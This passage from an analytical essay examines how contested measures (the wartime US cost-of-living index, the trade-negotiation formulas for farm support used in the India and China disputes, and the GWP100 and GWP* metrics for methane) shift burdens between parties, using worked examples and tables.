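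A better index probably would not have ended the dispute. The public members warned that a new round of general raises would push up prices and endanger the whole program. Meany said that the AFL had never agreed to base wages on the cost of living and that wages should rise with productivity. The two sides disagreed about wage policy, and each could argue its case more easily with its own figure for living costs.

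### The repairs

The Mitchell Committee's only explicit recommendation was to change the index's name. An earlier title had accurately stated whose purchases the index covered and in which years, but it was too long for everyday use. Union researchers and the Bureau agreed on "Consumer's Price Index for Moderate Income Families in Large Cities." Perkins refused to adopt it, telling Hinrichs that the critics didn't mind the name but "object to its shape and size." Her successor accepted the new name in July 1945.

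Officials dealt with the hidden price rises separately. After the war they let wages catch up with a 33 percent increase in living costs between January 1941 and September 1945, including a 5-point allowance for poor quality and missing goods. The Bureau mentioned the allowance in its monthly releases but never added it to the index. This was sensible because nobody could estimate the 5 points precisely, and officials could change a wage rule if needed. It also meant that the Bureau could stop mentioning the allowance in early 1947, as shortages eased, without revising its figures.

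The dispute led to Hinrichs's departure. When the post of commissioner became vacant in 1946, the head of the CIO proposed another candidate, with the support of the AFL's president. Mills and Mitchell both defended Hinrichs's work, but he resigned that July. In accepting the resignation, the new Secretary of Labor acknowledged that he could no longer appoint Hinrichs as commissioner. The Secretary promised to consult the professional associations of economists and statisticians, and the job then went to Ewan Clague, an experienced civil servant, rather than to the unions' candidate.

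In 1947, Clague set up separate advisory councils for unions and businesses, made up mostly of technical staff. He later suggested that serving on these councils had given General Motors and the United Auto Workers the confidence to use the index in their 1948 contract, according to *Ewan Clague*, the next chapter of the official history. Clague had an obvious interest in believing this, but it is plausible that people trust a figure more once they have questioned the staff who produce it.

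The contract raised pay by 8 cents an hour immediately. After that, pay would rise or fall by 1 cent for every 1.14 points the index moved, but it could fall by at most 4 cents however far prices dropped. Workers would also get an extra 3 cents an hour each year for rising productivity, much as Meany had wanted. By the end of 1951, about 3.5 million American workers had contracts with escalator clauses, most of them tied to the index.

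General Motors now needed a good index, and its executives lobbied Congress to reverse cuts to the Bureau's budget. When the Korean War brought new inflation in 1950, the Bureau quickly issued an interim revision to avoid repeating the wartime dispute. Its business advisers wanted to link the new series to the old one as of January 1950, while its labor advisers preferred June. The Bureau chose January but kept publishing the old series until six months after the full revision of 1953, which gave unions and employers time to rewrite their contracts.

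### Which explanation fits

Gaming accounts for only a small part of the 20 points in dispute. Some sellers reported lower prices than they charged, and some sold worse goods at the permitted price. They did this to evade price controls, and the resulting errors in the index were a by-product. The Mitchell Committee's figure of 3 to 4 points covers both these effects and those of ordinary shortages.

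The explanation based on choices built into the index does better. The fixed basket excluded moving costs from the start, and union researchers had questioned both the index's name and its treatment of quality before the cap existed. But they raised these points as advice, and the open attack came only after the index had risen past 15 percent and the cap had not changed.

The timing therefore favors the wrong-use explanation, as does the Mills Committee's verdict. But the wrong use can't have been wage setting in general, because the 1948 General Motors contract also used the index to set wages, and car workers moved house and ate in restaurants like everyone else. Under the Little Steel formula, a higher index gave workers nothing unless the government changed its policy. At General Motors, it raised their pay at the next quarterly review, under terms their own union had negotiated. The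 unions based their arguments on the choices built into the index, but they had a reason to make those arguments because of the cap.

Two things weaken this conclusion. Shortages and wage controls ended at about the same time as the repairs, so we can't tell how much the new name or the councils helped. And the most detailed accounts of the dispute come from the Bureau, which was a party to it.

### The same index in budget politics

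Later critics thought the index was too high. Around 1960 a review led by the economist George Stigler persuaded the Bureau to aim to measure the cost of maintaining a constant level of satisfaction instead of the cost of a fixed basket of goods. If beef becomes expensive and a family is nearly as happy with chicken, a fixed basket exaggerates the family's loss.

Errors in the Consumer Price Index had large consequences once Congress had tied pensions and tax brackets to it. In 1996 a commission appointed by the Senate Finance Committee and led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year. The commission attributed more than half of this to new products and quality improvements that the index missed. Meany and Thomas had also complained about quality, but they were worried that goods were getting worse.

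If prices rise by 3 percent a year and a pension rises by only 1.9 percent, after ten years the pension is about 10 percent smaller than it would have been with full increases. Congress did not make that cut. The Bureau changed some of its formulas, and in 2002 it introduced a chained index, which uses spending from both periods it compares and so accounts for the switch from beef to chicken. It usually rises a little more slowly than the ordinary index. President Obama proposed using it for Social Security in 2013 but dropped the idea from the next budget after many Democrats and groups representing retired people opposed it. Congress adopted it for tax brackets in 2017. Pensions still follow the CPI-W, so the government now adjusts them by a measure of inflation that usually rises faster than the one it uses for tax brackets.

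President Trump challenged the Bureau more directly on August 1, 2025, when he fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. The dispute was about employment figures, not prices. Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating a weak jobs report but offered no evidence. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) points out that the commissioner has no role in producing these estimates and sees them only shortly before release.

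Nobody has found evidence of manipulation since then either. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, notes that the Bureau later reported job losses and a jump in inflation, neither of which helped the president. Two former commissioners, one appointed by a Republican and one by a Democrat, called its data trustworthy in Straight Arrow's *Trump claims US economic data is 'rigged'*, though they feared future political interference. Brett Matsumoto, a career economist from inside the Bureau, took office as commissioner in August 2026.

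Lack of money and staff has done more visible damage to the price index. The Bureau reduced its sample of prices in 2025, and a government shutdown that autumn stopped it from collecting most October prices. *The Bureau of Labor Statistics says electricity prices rose 0.9% in October* (Foster, 2026) explains that the Bureau therefore could not publish a 12-month inflation rate for October 2026. The 2027 Social Security increase was not affected because it is based on data from July, August and September.

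Economists can estimate the missing month's figure by averaging the figures for the months before and after it. *October Inflation Comes in Warm* (econjared, 2026) uses this method to get a rate of about 4 percent, and the method has closely matched the published index in the past. But the Bureau warns that such estimates are not official. A landlord and tenant whose lease refers to the October-to-October change will have to agree on a substitute themselves.

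## How did trade negotiators reshape the measure of farm support?

Trade negotiators who wanted to limit farm subsidies in the late 1980s could write their own formula for measuring farm support, unlike American unions, which had to attack the cost-of-living index from outside because the Bureau of Labor Statistics controlled its formula. Economists had already built a well-regarded measure of how much governments help their farmers, and the main parties agreed fairly early to use something like it. They then spent years proposing changes to it, and each party's changes tended to make its own policies look better.

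### What the original measure counted

The economist Tim Josling developed the Producer Subsidy Equivalent (PSE) in the early 1970s. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted it in 1982. It estimates how much money farm policies transfer to farmers from taxpayers and consumers. O'Connor (1994), in *Agricultural Protectionism and Multilateral Trade Negotiations in the GATT*, gives the formula:

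PSE = Q(Pd − Pw) + D + B − L

Q is the quantity farmers produce, Pd is the price they receive at home, and Pw is the world price. D stands for direct payments to farmers, B for all other support from the government's budget, and L for levies farmers pay.

The first term, market price support, caused most of the later trouble. A government that keeps out cheap imports makes shoppers pay more for food, and the extra money reaches farmers without appearing in any budget. Economists can estimate this support from the gap between domestic and foreign prices. If farmers receive $50 a tonne for wheat that costs $40 abroad, the support is $10 a tonne. To compare countries, economists divide total support by what farmers receive, including direct payments and minus levies. With no other payments or levies, support in this example is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent.

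OECD staff said they had designed the PSE only to measure what consumers and taxpayers transfer to farmers. It doesn't show how much a policy hurts farmers in other countries. Suppose one government guarantees wheat farmers a price of $50 by topping up the world price of $40 from its budget, while another does it by raising the price consumers pay to $50. Farmers grow the same amount in both countries, and the PSE is the same. But people in the second country buy less wheat, so more of the crop goes to the world market.

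The PSE also takes world prices as given. The United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, were selling subsidised surpluses abroad, which pushed those prices down. A small country with modest protection could therefore have a wider price gap than it would have had in a free market. The OECD acknowledged this problem, which mattered more for deciding who had to cut support than for describing transfers.

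### Each party proposes a formula

The Uruguay Round of trade talks ran from 1986 to 1993 and was the first concentrated attempt to reform world farm trade. The main parties were the United States, the EC and the Cairns Group, an alliance of farm exporters. They wanted an aggregate measure of support that they could write into a treaty and then reduce.

*Bringing Agriculture into the GATT*, a paper by a task force of economists for the International Agricultural Trade Research Consortium, explained why the PSE was awkward for this purpose. In its example, a government cuts its wheat price from $50 to $48 while the world price rises from $40 to $44. Measured support falls from 20 percent to 8 percent, mostly because the world price rose. If the world price had stayed at $40, support would have fallen only to 17 percent. A fall in the world price could also put a government in breach of its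 promise even if it had changed nothing. The task force concluded that "no country will bind a commitment on a basis that it cannot control."

The proposals differed mainly in how they treated the price gap and the quantity:

| Measure | Proposed by | How it counts price support |
|---|---|---|
| Producer Subsidy Equivalent | OECD (existing measure) | Q(Pd − Pw) |
| Trade Distortion Equivalent | Canada | w × Q(Pd − Pw) |
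| Support Measurement Unit, no quota | EC | Q(Pd − Pref) |
| Support Measurement Unit, with quota | EC | Qs(Ps − Pref) |
| Adjusted PSE | United States | Qe(Pd − Pref) |

Canada's Trade Distortion Equivalent weighted each part of the PSE according to how much it distorted trade. If direct payments had a weight of 0.5, a government that spent $100 million on them would report $50 million. This dealt with the main objection to the PSE, but Canada gave no explicit guidance on what the weights should be. Two economists suggested that they would lie between 0 and 1, a range that O'Connor calls rather wide. Governments would have had to negotiate every weight, and each had reason to argue that its preferred programme did not distort trade.

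The EC's Support Measurement Unit (SMU) replaced the current world price with Pref, a fixed average of world prices in 1986–88. The European Commission argued that a government could then make a commitment "knowing precisely to what it is committing itself." The SMU also gave credit for production quotas, which the EC used for milk. Support was the quota (Qs) multiplied by the gap between Pref and a shadow price (Ps), the lowest price at which farmers would willingly produce the quota amount. Suppose farmers receive 50 a tonne but would have filled an 80-tonne quota at 44, and the reference price is 40. Support would be 10 × 80 = 800 under the PSE, but only 4 × 80 = 320 under the SMU.

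The level of the reference price also mattered. O'Connor thinks farmers should have pressed for a low one, because a percentage cut would then leave a larger gap between the support price and the reference price. But farmers would receive less. Cutting the gap by 30 percent would lower a support price of 150 to 135 if the reference price were 100, but to 129 if it were 80. For cereals, the EC used a reference price of 90.33 ECU (its accounting currency) a tonne, slightly higher than the 84.94 that O'Connor calculated from OECD data.

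By autumn 1990 the United States and the Cairns Group had also accepted a fixed reference price, though they wanted periodic reviews of it. The American version of the measure counted only Qe, the quantity eligible for support. This suited American programmes, because farmers could choose not to join them and Congress had just made 15 percent of participants' land ineligible for direct payments. Counting only eligible output did much less for the EC's dairy policy, because all European milk was eligible, even milk produced above the quota.

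### Did support for EC dairy farmers fall?

O'Connor calculated support for EC dairy farmers under three of these formulas. The figures are in millions of ECU.

| Measure | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | Change, 1986–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSE | 25,213 | 22,333 | 20,375 | 20,691 | 24,960 | −1% |
| Adjusted PSE | 22,758 | 21,527 | 22,995 | 25,186 | 27,266 | +20% |
| SMU | 14,566 | 12,232 | 11,692 | 12,507 | 12,886 | −12% |

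Between 1986 and 1990, support for the same dairy herd under the same policies hardly changed, rose by a fifth or fell by an eighth, depending on the measure. The PSE dipped in the middle of the period partly because world dairy prices reached historic highs in 1989, which narrowed the gap between European and world prices. The adjusted PSE did not reflect that change because it used a fixed reference price. The SMU was much lower throughout because it replaced the price farmers received with a shadow price.

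The choice of formula would have determined how much more the EC had to cut support. The EC was offering a 30 percent cut from the 1986 level. For dairy, that came to about 4,370 million ECU under the SMU, and the EC had already achieved 1,680 million of it by 1990. Under the adjusted PSE, the required cut would have been about 6,830 million, and support had risen by 4,508 million over the same period.

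Each figure has a reasonable use. Of the three, the PSE best measures what Europeans were paying their dairy farmers, and the adjusted PSE best measures what policy would have cost at constant world prices. The SMU is meant to measure how far policy encouraged farmers to produce too much, which is closest to what foreign competitors cared about, but it relies on a price that nobody observes. O'Connor had to estimate that price from how strongly farmers respond to price changes, using an elasticity of 0.75 (a 1 percent higher price brings 0.75 percent more milk). British officials thought the Commission had used something between 0.7 and 0.8, but the true figure was unknown. With an elasticity of 0.7, the SMU falls by about 19 percent between 1986 and 1990 instead of 12, though O'Connor considers the effect of this choice slight.

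The parties' offers also differed in size. The United States and the Cairns Group wanted cuts of 75 percent over ten years. Using the same adjusted measure for all three offers, O'Connor estimated that the EC's would have left support for cereals in 1995 about 4.5 billion ECU higher than either of the others. A common formula would have made that disagreement easier to see, but would not have settled it.

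### What went into the treaty

The talks broke down in Brussels in December 1990, after the EC refused to accept a separate cut in export subsidies. It argued that cutting the SMU would automatically lower tariffs and export subsidies. O'Connor tested this by simulating the world wheat market and found that import tariffs fell in line with the SMU, but export subsidies did not. A simulation of one crop isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the Americans and the Cairns Group had a good reason to reject a single measure for everything.

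Negotiators concluded the final agreement in December 1993, with separate targets for tariffs, export subsidies and domestic support. Developed countries had to cut domestic support by 20 percent over six years. The United States and the EC had already settled most of the farm terms between themselves, and they exempted the direct payments both relied on. O'Connor notes that the EC's payments did not strictly meet the conditions for the exemption and that negotiators exempted them anyway to get a deal.

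The treaty, the Agreement on Agriculture of the new World Trade Organization (WTO), calculates market price support like this:

Market price support = (administered price − reference price) × eligible production

The administered price is the price at which the government promises to buy. The reference price is normally the country's average import or export price in 1986–88. Eligible production is the amount that farmers are entitled to sell at the administered price. Governments multiply the gap between the two prices by eligible production, then add certain subsidies to get the Aggregate Measurement of Support (AMS) for each product.

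This kind of support does not count if it is at most 5 percent of the value of a product's output in a developed country, or 10 percent in a developing one. A developing country whose rice crop is worth $10 billion may therefore provide up to $1 billion of it for rice without any of it counting. China negotiated a limit of 8.5 percent when it joined the WTO (Ahn and Orden, 2020, *China ‒ Domestic Support for Agricultural Producers*).

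For some countries the allowance is only a threshold. Those that had supported their farmers heavily in 1986–88 received a total entitlement, which they had to reduce but could keep using. Only 33 WTO members have one today. India received none, because its administered prices in 1986–88 were below world prices and its calculated support was negative for most crops. The 10 percent allowance is therefore a ceiling on India's support for every product. India still objects that the baseline favours countries that subsidised heavily in those years.

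### One rice crop, four answers

For about fifteen years, the 1986–88 reference price stayed close enough to market prices to cause little trouble. Then food prices surged. According to Glauber's *Public Stockholding Programs and the WTO*, India raised its administered price for rice by 35 percent in 2007/08. By 2012/13 that price had reached $344.67 a tonne, well above the fixed reference price of $262.51 but still below India's average market price.

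The result of the treaty formula depends on two choices, one of which is the currency. India's original tables gave the reference price in rupees, but its later annual reports to the WTO, called notifications, converted it into dollars at the 1986–88 exchange rate. A dollar bought about 13 rupees in 1986–88 and about 60 in 2013, according to Brink's *Support to Agriculture in India in 1995-2013* (2014). In dollars, the price gap is $344.67 − $262.51 = $82.16 a tonne. In rupees, the reference price is 262.51 × 13, or about 3,400, and the administered price is 344.67 × 60, or about 20,700. The gap is then about 17,300 rupees, or $288 at the 2013 rate.

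The other choice is the quantity. India counts only the rice its government actually buys, while its critics count the whole crop. Suppose for this example that the government buys a third of the crop, and value all of it at the administered price. Support as a share of the crop's value is then:

| | Only purchases count | Whole crop counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference price fixed in dollars | 8% | 24% |
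| Reference price fixed in rupees | 28% | 83% |

India is within its 10 percent limit only if it wins both arguments. The figures are approximate. The exchange rate of 60 rupees to the dollar is from slightly after this harvest, but at 50 the highest figure would still be 80 percent. Valuing the crop at its higher market price would lower all four figures.

India's critics have the better case under the treaty's wording. India's original tables used rupees and total production, and the treaty requires later calculations to take those data and methods into account. Brink concludes that India's currency conversion appears to depart from the fixed reference price the treaty requires.

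The critics' figure is much less convincing as economics, because most of the gap between 3,400 and 20,700 rupees comes from a quarter of a century of inflation. India's switch to dollars corrects for much of this, because the rupee lost value as Indian prices rose. The treaty requires members to give "due consideration" to excessive inflation when they review each other's policies. But it doesn't define "excessive", and Brink doubts that the clause lets a country rewrite its own calculation.

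The OECD measures price support against the current world price instead of the old one. Ahn and Orden report that its estimates for Indian rice, wheat and cotton were mostly negative from 2005 to 2019, implying that farmers on balance received less than the world price. The American method, by contrast, put support for Indian rice at more than 70 percent.

India's purchases may still affect trade. In an example from Glauber, a crop is equally likely to sell for $100 or $200 a tonne, so a farmer expects $150. If the government promises to buy at $140, the farmer gets either $140 or $200 and expects $170. The promise gives the farmer a reason to plant more, even though the promised price is below the expected market price. India's rice exports grew by 86 percent in volume between 2012/13 and 2022/23. Exporters elsewhere have a real complaint, even if the treaty formula is a poor measure of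 the purchases' effect on trade.

### Counter-notifications and a truce

In May 2018 the United States submitted its own calculation of India's support to the WTO's Committee on Agriculture. USTR's *United States Issues First-Ever WTO Counter Notification Against India's Market Price Support* (2018) objects to the quantities and currency conversions India used, its omission of bonuses paid by Indian states, and its failure to report the value of its crops, which is needed to check support against the 10 percent limit. According to Third World Network, the United States calculated support for 2010–13 at over 60 percent of crop value for wheat and over 70 percent for rice.

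Similar filings followed on cotton, sugarcane and pulses. Rediff Money's *WTO Accuses India of Excessive Wheat, Rice Support* (2024) reports that in November 2024 five members, including Argentina and Canada, put India's rice support at over 87 percent. ThePrint reported that India categorically rejected their calculations at that month's committee meeting.

The United States, Australia, Paraguay and Ukraine filed another counter notification against India in March 2026. They calculated India's support for rice at 86 percent for 2023/24. USA Rice's *USTR Files Fourth WTO Counter Notification Against India's Rice and Wheat Subsidies* (2026) says this figure is too low because of how India classifies its rice. USA Rice represents American growers and millers, who compete with Indian exporters, and has been asking for a formal legal case since the Obama administration.

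India and other developing countries wanted the WTO to exempt the grain that governments buy for public food stocks from its limits on farm support. At a 2013 conference in Bali, members instead agreed to a "peace clause". It bars cases against a developing country for exceeding its limit through a stockholding programme that already existed, provided that the country reports the breach, supplies data and avoids distorting trade. The clause covers only traditional staple foods. Members meant it to last until they found a permanent solution, which they are still seeking.

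Only India has used the clause, and it now reports exceeding the limit for rice even by its own method. In April 2026, it notified about $7.6 billion of rice support for 2024–25 and invoked the clause again, according to Kanth (2026) in *Trade*.

The counter-notifications began more than four years after the peace clause was agreed at Bali, which suggests that the dispute was about more than the penalty. One reason may be that the clause's protection is conditional, so a high figure helps opponents argue that India is distorting trade and doesn't deserve it. The figures also matter in the talks over what should replace the clause.

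Those talks made no progress at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Before the conference, India had proposed continuing work on a permanent solution for food stocks and ending the support entitlements that other members hold from the original deal, Geneva Watch (2026) reported. People familiar with the discussions told Kanth that the United States insisted on removing references to past ministerial decisions, which India wanted to keep. The conference produced decisions on small economies and some technical rules, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), but none on food stocks or domestic support.

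### How China met its limit

A WTO panel has ruled on some of the same questions in a case against China. The United States complained in 2016 that China had exceeded its 8.5 percent allowance for wheat, rice and corn. For wheat in 2012–15, Ahn and Orden compare these averages:

| Reading | Reference years | Wheat counted, million tonnes a year | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1996–98 | 19.4 | 3.7% |
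| Panel | 1996–98 | 98.0 | 18.6% |
| United States | 1986–88 | 98.4 | 61.9% |

The panel accepted China's reference years, although the treaty specifies 1986–88. China had used prices from 1996–98 when it negotiated its entry to the WTO, and the panel thought it would be inconsistent to measure China's starting point with one set of prices and its later support with another. Using the later years raised the reference price for wheat from 431 to 1,698 yuan a tonne. The decision was sensible in China's case, but it may give countries that joined the WTO later more room to support their farmers than founding members like India have.

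The panel mostly sided with the United States on quantity. Chinese farmers in the designated provinces could have sold any wheat of adequate quality to the government at the support price, so the panel treated all of it as eligible, whether or not the government bought it. On this reading, China had exceeded its limits for wheat and rice in all four years. The panel did not evaluate corn, because China had ended that programme.

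But the panel did not rule out that a government could limit eligible production by capping its purchases in advance, and China did this for 2020. It set a maximum of 37 million tonnes for wheat, nearly twice what it had bought in an average year, and a support price of 2,240 yuan a tonne. The price gap was 2,240 − 1,698 = 542 yuan a tonne. Multiplied by 37 million tonnes, this gives about 20 billion yuan, or 6.9 percent of the crop's value, which is below the limit. If China had still had to count 98 million tonnes, the figure would have been about 18 percent.

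This is close to gaming, because the cap changed the measured figure far more than it changed the support. Government purchases raise the market price for all farmers, including those who sell to someone else. China did make some real changes. By 2019 it had cut the support price by 5 percent for wheat and 16 percent for one type of rice, and had ended some seed subsidies. The cap also limits future policy, since China can't raise its support price much without buying less. The United States was not satisfied and asked for permission to retaliate in July 2020. By September the two countries were back before a panel.

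The same approach would not help India much if the reference price has to stay in rupees. In the rice example, counting only a third of the crop still gives 28 percent. India would have to buy far less grain than it does now, even though the OECD finds that its farmers receive little or no price support. Chinese wheat farmers received price support of about 32 percent by the OECD's estimate, yet China could meet its limit with modest changes.

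### Should the old price stay?

The best argument for a fixed reference price is still the one made in the 1980s. Governments set support prices before the harvest, when they can't know what the world price will be or what their currency will be worth. With a fixed reference price, they can work out in advance how high a support price the rules allow.

Moving the reference price would create other problems. Several groups of developing countries have proposed using a five-year average that leaves out the highest and lowest years. Glauber tested this on wheat. Prices were high around 2012 and then collapsed, so in 2016 the average would have been 68 percent above the market price. A government could have guaranteed farmers that average and reported no price support.

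But a reference price that is never updated stops measuring support. Glauber shows in *State of the Agricultural Negotiations and Prospects for Progress at MC14* that by 2010 grain prices were 70 to 100 percent above their 1986–88 level. A government could then exceed its limit while paying farmers less than the market price. Each year, inflation reduces the room for support that a country negotiated, although nobody voted to reduce it.

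Negotiators knew about this risk. A December 1990 draft of the treaty allowed for "periodic reassessment" of the reference price, as the Cairns Group and the United States had proposed. The final rule contains no schedule for reassessment. Adding one now would be hard because rice exporters would lose their strongest figures against India. Updating the price for all members could also give rich countries more room to support American sugar or European dairy farmers, so even governments that dislike the old price have reason to hesitate.

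Glauber nevertheless thinks an update is overdue, because a moving average would be imperfect but more accurate than the price now used. This seems right, as long as members don't expect a better formula to settle the whole argument. A separate limit for large exporters might do more to address the fears of India's competitors. Brazil proposed something similar in 2022, with a plan that would exempt the food stocks of the poorest countries and some food importers, but only if they held small stocks and exported little.

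### Why the OECD's series kept its standing

The OECD still publishes its original measure, now called the Producer Support Estimate, and economists still use it to check the WTO's figures. Ahn and Orden use it to judge China and India, and Glauber uses it to show that support, particularly in developed countries, fell from around 30 percent of the value of production in 1995 to about 15 percent in 2025.

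The OECD has the advantage of never having had to freeze its prices. It compares domestic prices with current world prices every year, and when the result changes, its staff publish a separate breakdown of the causes. For wheat in 1989, they calculated that the rise in world prices alone would have reduced the PSE by 46 percent; the actual fall was 40 percent. Readers could see that the drop did not come from policy reform. The EC wanted to solve the same problem by fixing the price in the formula, which suits a treaty better but hides every later change in the market.

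The OECD can also improve its methods without changing anyone's legal duties under the WTO. This supports the wrong-use explanation, since the PSE continued to serve its original purpose while measures derived from it caused disputes. But the explanation is incomplete, because the PSE always contained debatable choices, such as ignoring a large country's effect on world prices, and trade negotiators exposed them. The PSE has also been used in at least one rule without obviously losing standing. According to IATRC, the free trade agreement between the United States and Canada used PSEs as a trigger.

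Economists still use the series, but that doesn't mean governments would accept it as a basis for binding limits. India might welcome it for rice, where its measured support is mostly negative, but China would have much less reason to, because its measured wheat support is nearly four times its allowance.

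## Can the choice of a climate metric shift burdens between countries?

Climate negotiators had to add up gases that behave quite differently in the air. A government that promises to cut its total greenhouse gas emissions needs a common unit to tell whether closing a coal plant makes up for keeping more cows. The usual unit is the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂-equivalent). Cattle and sheep produce methane as they digest grass, so countries with large herds care a lot about how many of these units a tonne of methane counts for.

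### How methane got its number

Methane traps much more heat than CO₂ while it lasts, but it breaks down within about 12 years, whereas CO₂ accumulates. Global Warming Potential over 100 years (GWP100) puts both on one scale by comparing the heat that a tonne of each traps over a century:

GWP100 = heat trapped in 100 years by 1 tonne of the gas ÷ heat trapped in 100 years by 1 tonne of CO₂

Over 100 years, a tonne of methane traps about 28 times as much heat as a tonne of CO₂, so a country that emits 1 million tonnes of methane reports 28 million tonnes of CO₂-equivalent. There is no physical reason to choose 100 years over another period. Over a short period, methane traps about 80 times as much heat as CO₂, and campaigners use this figure in Greenpeace's *NZ's controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (2026).

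The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, introduced global warming potential (GWP) in 1990 to help governments evaluate their options, using periods of 20, 100 and 500 years as illustrations. Negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol adopted the 100-year version, GWP100, and counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In December 2018 the parties to the Paris Agreement chose GWP100 again for reporting national emissions, though not for setting targets, and allowed countries to report other metrics too.

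Cain, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on 'Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics'*, point out that methane's GWP100 value has never been stable. The IPCC's fifth assessment gives it as 28 without certain climate feedbacks and 34 with them. Depending on the value used, a million tonnes of methane could count as 21, 28 or 34 million tonnes of CO₂. The UN's technical advisers had acknowledged that GWP100 is poorly suited to short-lived gases, but they repeatedly failed to agree on a metric.

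### Counting the change instead of the amount

Moriarty and Daly (2025), in *Basing Ireland’s carbon budgets on temperature neutrality would undermine obligations*, compare CO₂ to water filling a bath with a blocked plughole, and methane to the foam from bubble bath. Every litre of water raises the level permanently. The foam gradually disappears, so adding bubble bath at a steady rate keeps the foam at the same height.

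A group of mostly British climate scientists designed GWP* (pronounced "GWP star") to reflect this difference. Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, give its current formula for methane:

Warming-equivalent emissions = 128 × methane this year − 120 × methane 20 years ago

The 128 represents methane's strong initial effect, and the 120 represents the part of that effect that fades as older methane breaks down. A source that steadily emits one tonne of methane a year therefore counts as 128 − 120 = 8 tonnes of CO₂ a year, compared with 28 under GWP100. A new source emitting the same amount counts as 128 tonnes a year for its first 20 years. If a country's methane emissions fall by about 6 percent over 20 years, they count as zero.

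Now take a large livestock country whose methane has fallen by 10 percent over 20 years, and a small emitter whose methane has doubled.

| | Livestock country | Small emitter |
|---|---|---|
| Methane 20 years ago, tonnes | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Methane now, tonnes | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| GWP100, million tonnes | 25.2 | 2.8 |
| GWP*, million tonnes | −4.8 | 6.8 |
| GWP* after 20 more years at today's level, million tonnes | 7.2 | 0.8 |

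The livestock country's GWP* figure is 128 × 0.9 − 120 × 1 = −4.8. It emits nine times as much methane as the small country, but its negative figure makes it look as if it were removing CO₂ from the air. Both countries' GWP* figures reflect real changes in warming, because the livestock country's methane is warming the planet slightly less than it used to and the small country's is warming it more. The livestock country's figure becomes the higher one again once both countries hold their methane emissions steady.

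The choice of metric becomes a problem if a treaty requires both countries to reach zero. Under GWP100, the livestock country would have to offset 25.2 million tonnes. Under GWP*, it would have 4.8 million tonnes to spare, which it could use to keep burning oil, while the small emitter's task would more than double.

### Who gains among real countries

Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, calculated methane emissions per person under both metrics for 2015. They appear to have used an early version of GWP*, which gave constant emissions no weight. The last column below converts their results to the 2021 formula by adding 0.28 times the GWP100 figure to 0.85 times their GWP* figure.

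| Tonnes per person | GWP100 | GWP*, early version | GWP*, 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| Ireland | 3.2 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| India | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Rogelj and Schleussner object that GWP* gives countries a right to go on polluting because they polluted before, which ethicists call grandfathering. Each country's own past emissions are its reference value, so the metric favors a rich country with a huge, stable herd over a poor country that is building one up. Rogelj and Schleussner accept that GWP* has scientific merit when applied globally, but they think nobody should apply it to single countries.

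The newer formula weakens their most striking result, since New Zealand moves back above Brazil and China. The problem remains, because Ireland's figure is still negative and China's still positive, although the average Irish person accounts for well over twice as much methane as the average Chinese person.

They also worry about how a government could use a negative figure. They estimate that halving methane emissions between 2015 and 2035 would give New Zealand room for extra CO₂ equal to about two and a half years of its 2015 emissions.

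### Is a metric the same thing as a fair share?

Cain and colleagues, several of whom developed GWP*, reply that a metric should measure how emissions affect temperature, and policymakers should decide who must cut. In their example, three sources each emit 1 tonne of methane a year. One has done so for decades, one is new and one has just halved its emissions. GWP100 gives 28 tonnes for all three, while the 2021 version of GWP* gives 8, 128 and −112 for the first 20 years. The Paris Agreement sets a temperature goal, so they think the GWP* figures, which follow temperature, are more useful.

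In their view, GWP* even makes it easier to hold countries responsible for past emissions, provided that the count starts early enough. Suppose the livestock country's methane emissions in the example above had jumped from zero to a million tonnes a year. Under GWP*, that increase would have counted as 128 million tonnes of CO₂-equivalent a year for 20 years, or 2.56 billion in total. *Retrospective and projected warming-equivalent emissions from global livestock and cattle* uses the IPCC's best estimate that a trillion tonnes of CO₂ warms the world by 0.45°C. By that estimate, the country would have contributed about a thousandth of a degree of warming. The small emitter's original 50,000 tonnes would have contributed a twentieth as much. The livestock country's responsibility appears small only if the count begins after its herd was already large.

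Rogelj and Schleussner used a related approach with zero as the reference value and got more than 40 tonnes per person for New Zealand. Cain and colleagues think they misapplied the formula. The criticism seems fair if anyone repeats the calculation every year, because it would then treat the same herd as new each time. Rogelj and Schleussner (2021) published a rebuttal.

Cain and colleagues' best argument is that warming from past CO₂ and past methane should be treated consistently. A country that reaches net-zero CO₂ stops adding to warming, but the warming from its past CO₂ remains, and climate plans generally do not require the country to undo it. Cain and colleagues ask why a country should have to undo the warming from its past methane. Rogelj and Schleussner's practical answer is that methane's warming fades when emissions fall and that ways to cut methane are readily available. Cain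 and colleagues respond that removing CO₂ from the air would also lower temperatures, and that calling one kind of warming avoidable and the other not is a value judgement.

The two sides also disagree about what governments promised in the Paris Agreement, which names no metric. Rogelj and Schleussner argue that the studies behind the agreement used GWP100, so a later switch would change the promise without renegotiation. Cain and colleagues answer that only the parties can say what the agreement means. Rogelj and Schleussner have the stronger argument on fairness, because a government that planned around one metric can reasonably complain if others start using another.

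### New Zealand's new target

Advisers and ministers in two governments have drawn targets from the idea behind zero under GWP*, though Cain and colleagues never said that every country should aim for it. The standard is usually called "no additional warming" or "temperature neutrality", and a country meets it when it stops adding to the warming it has already caused.

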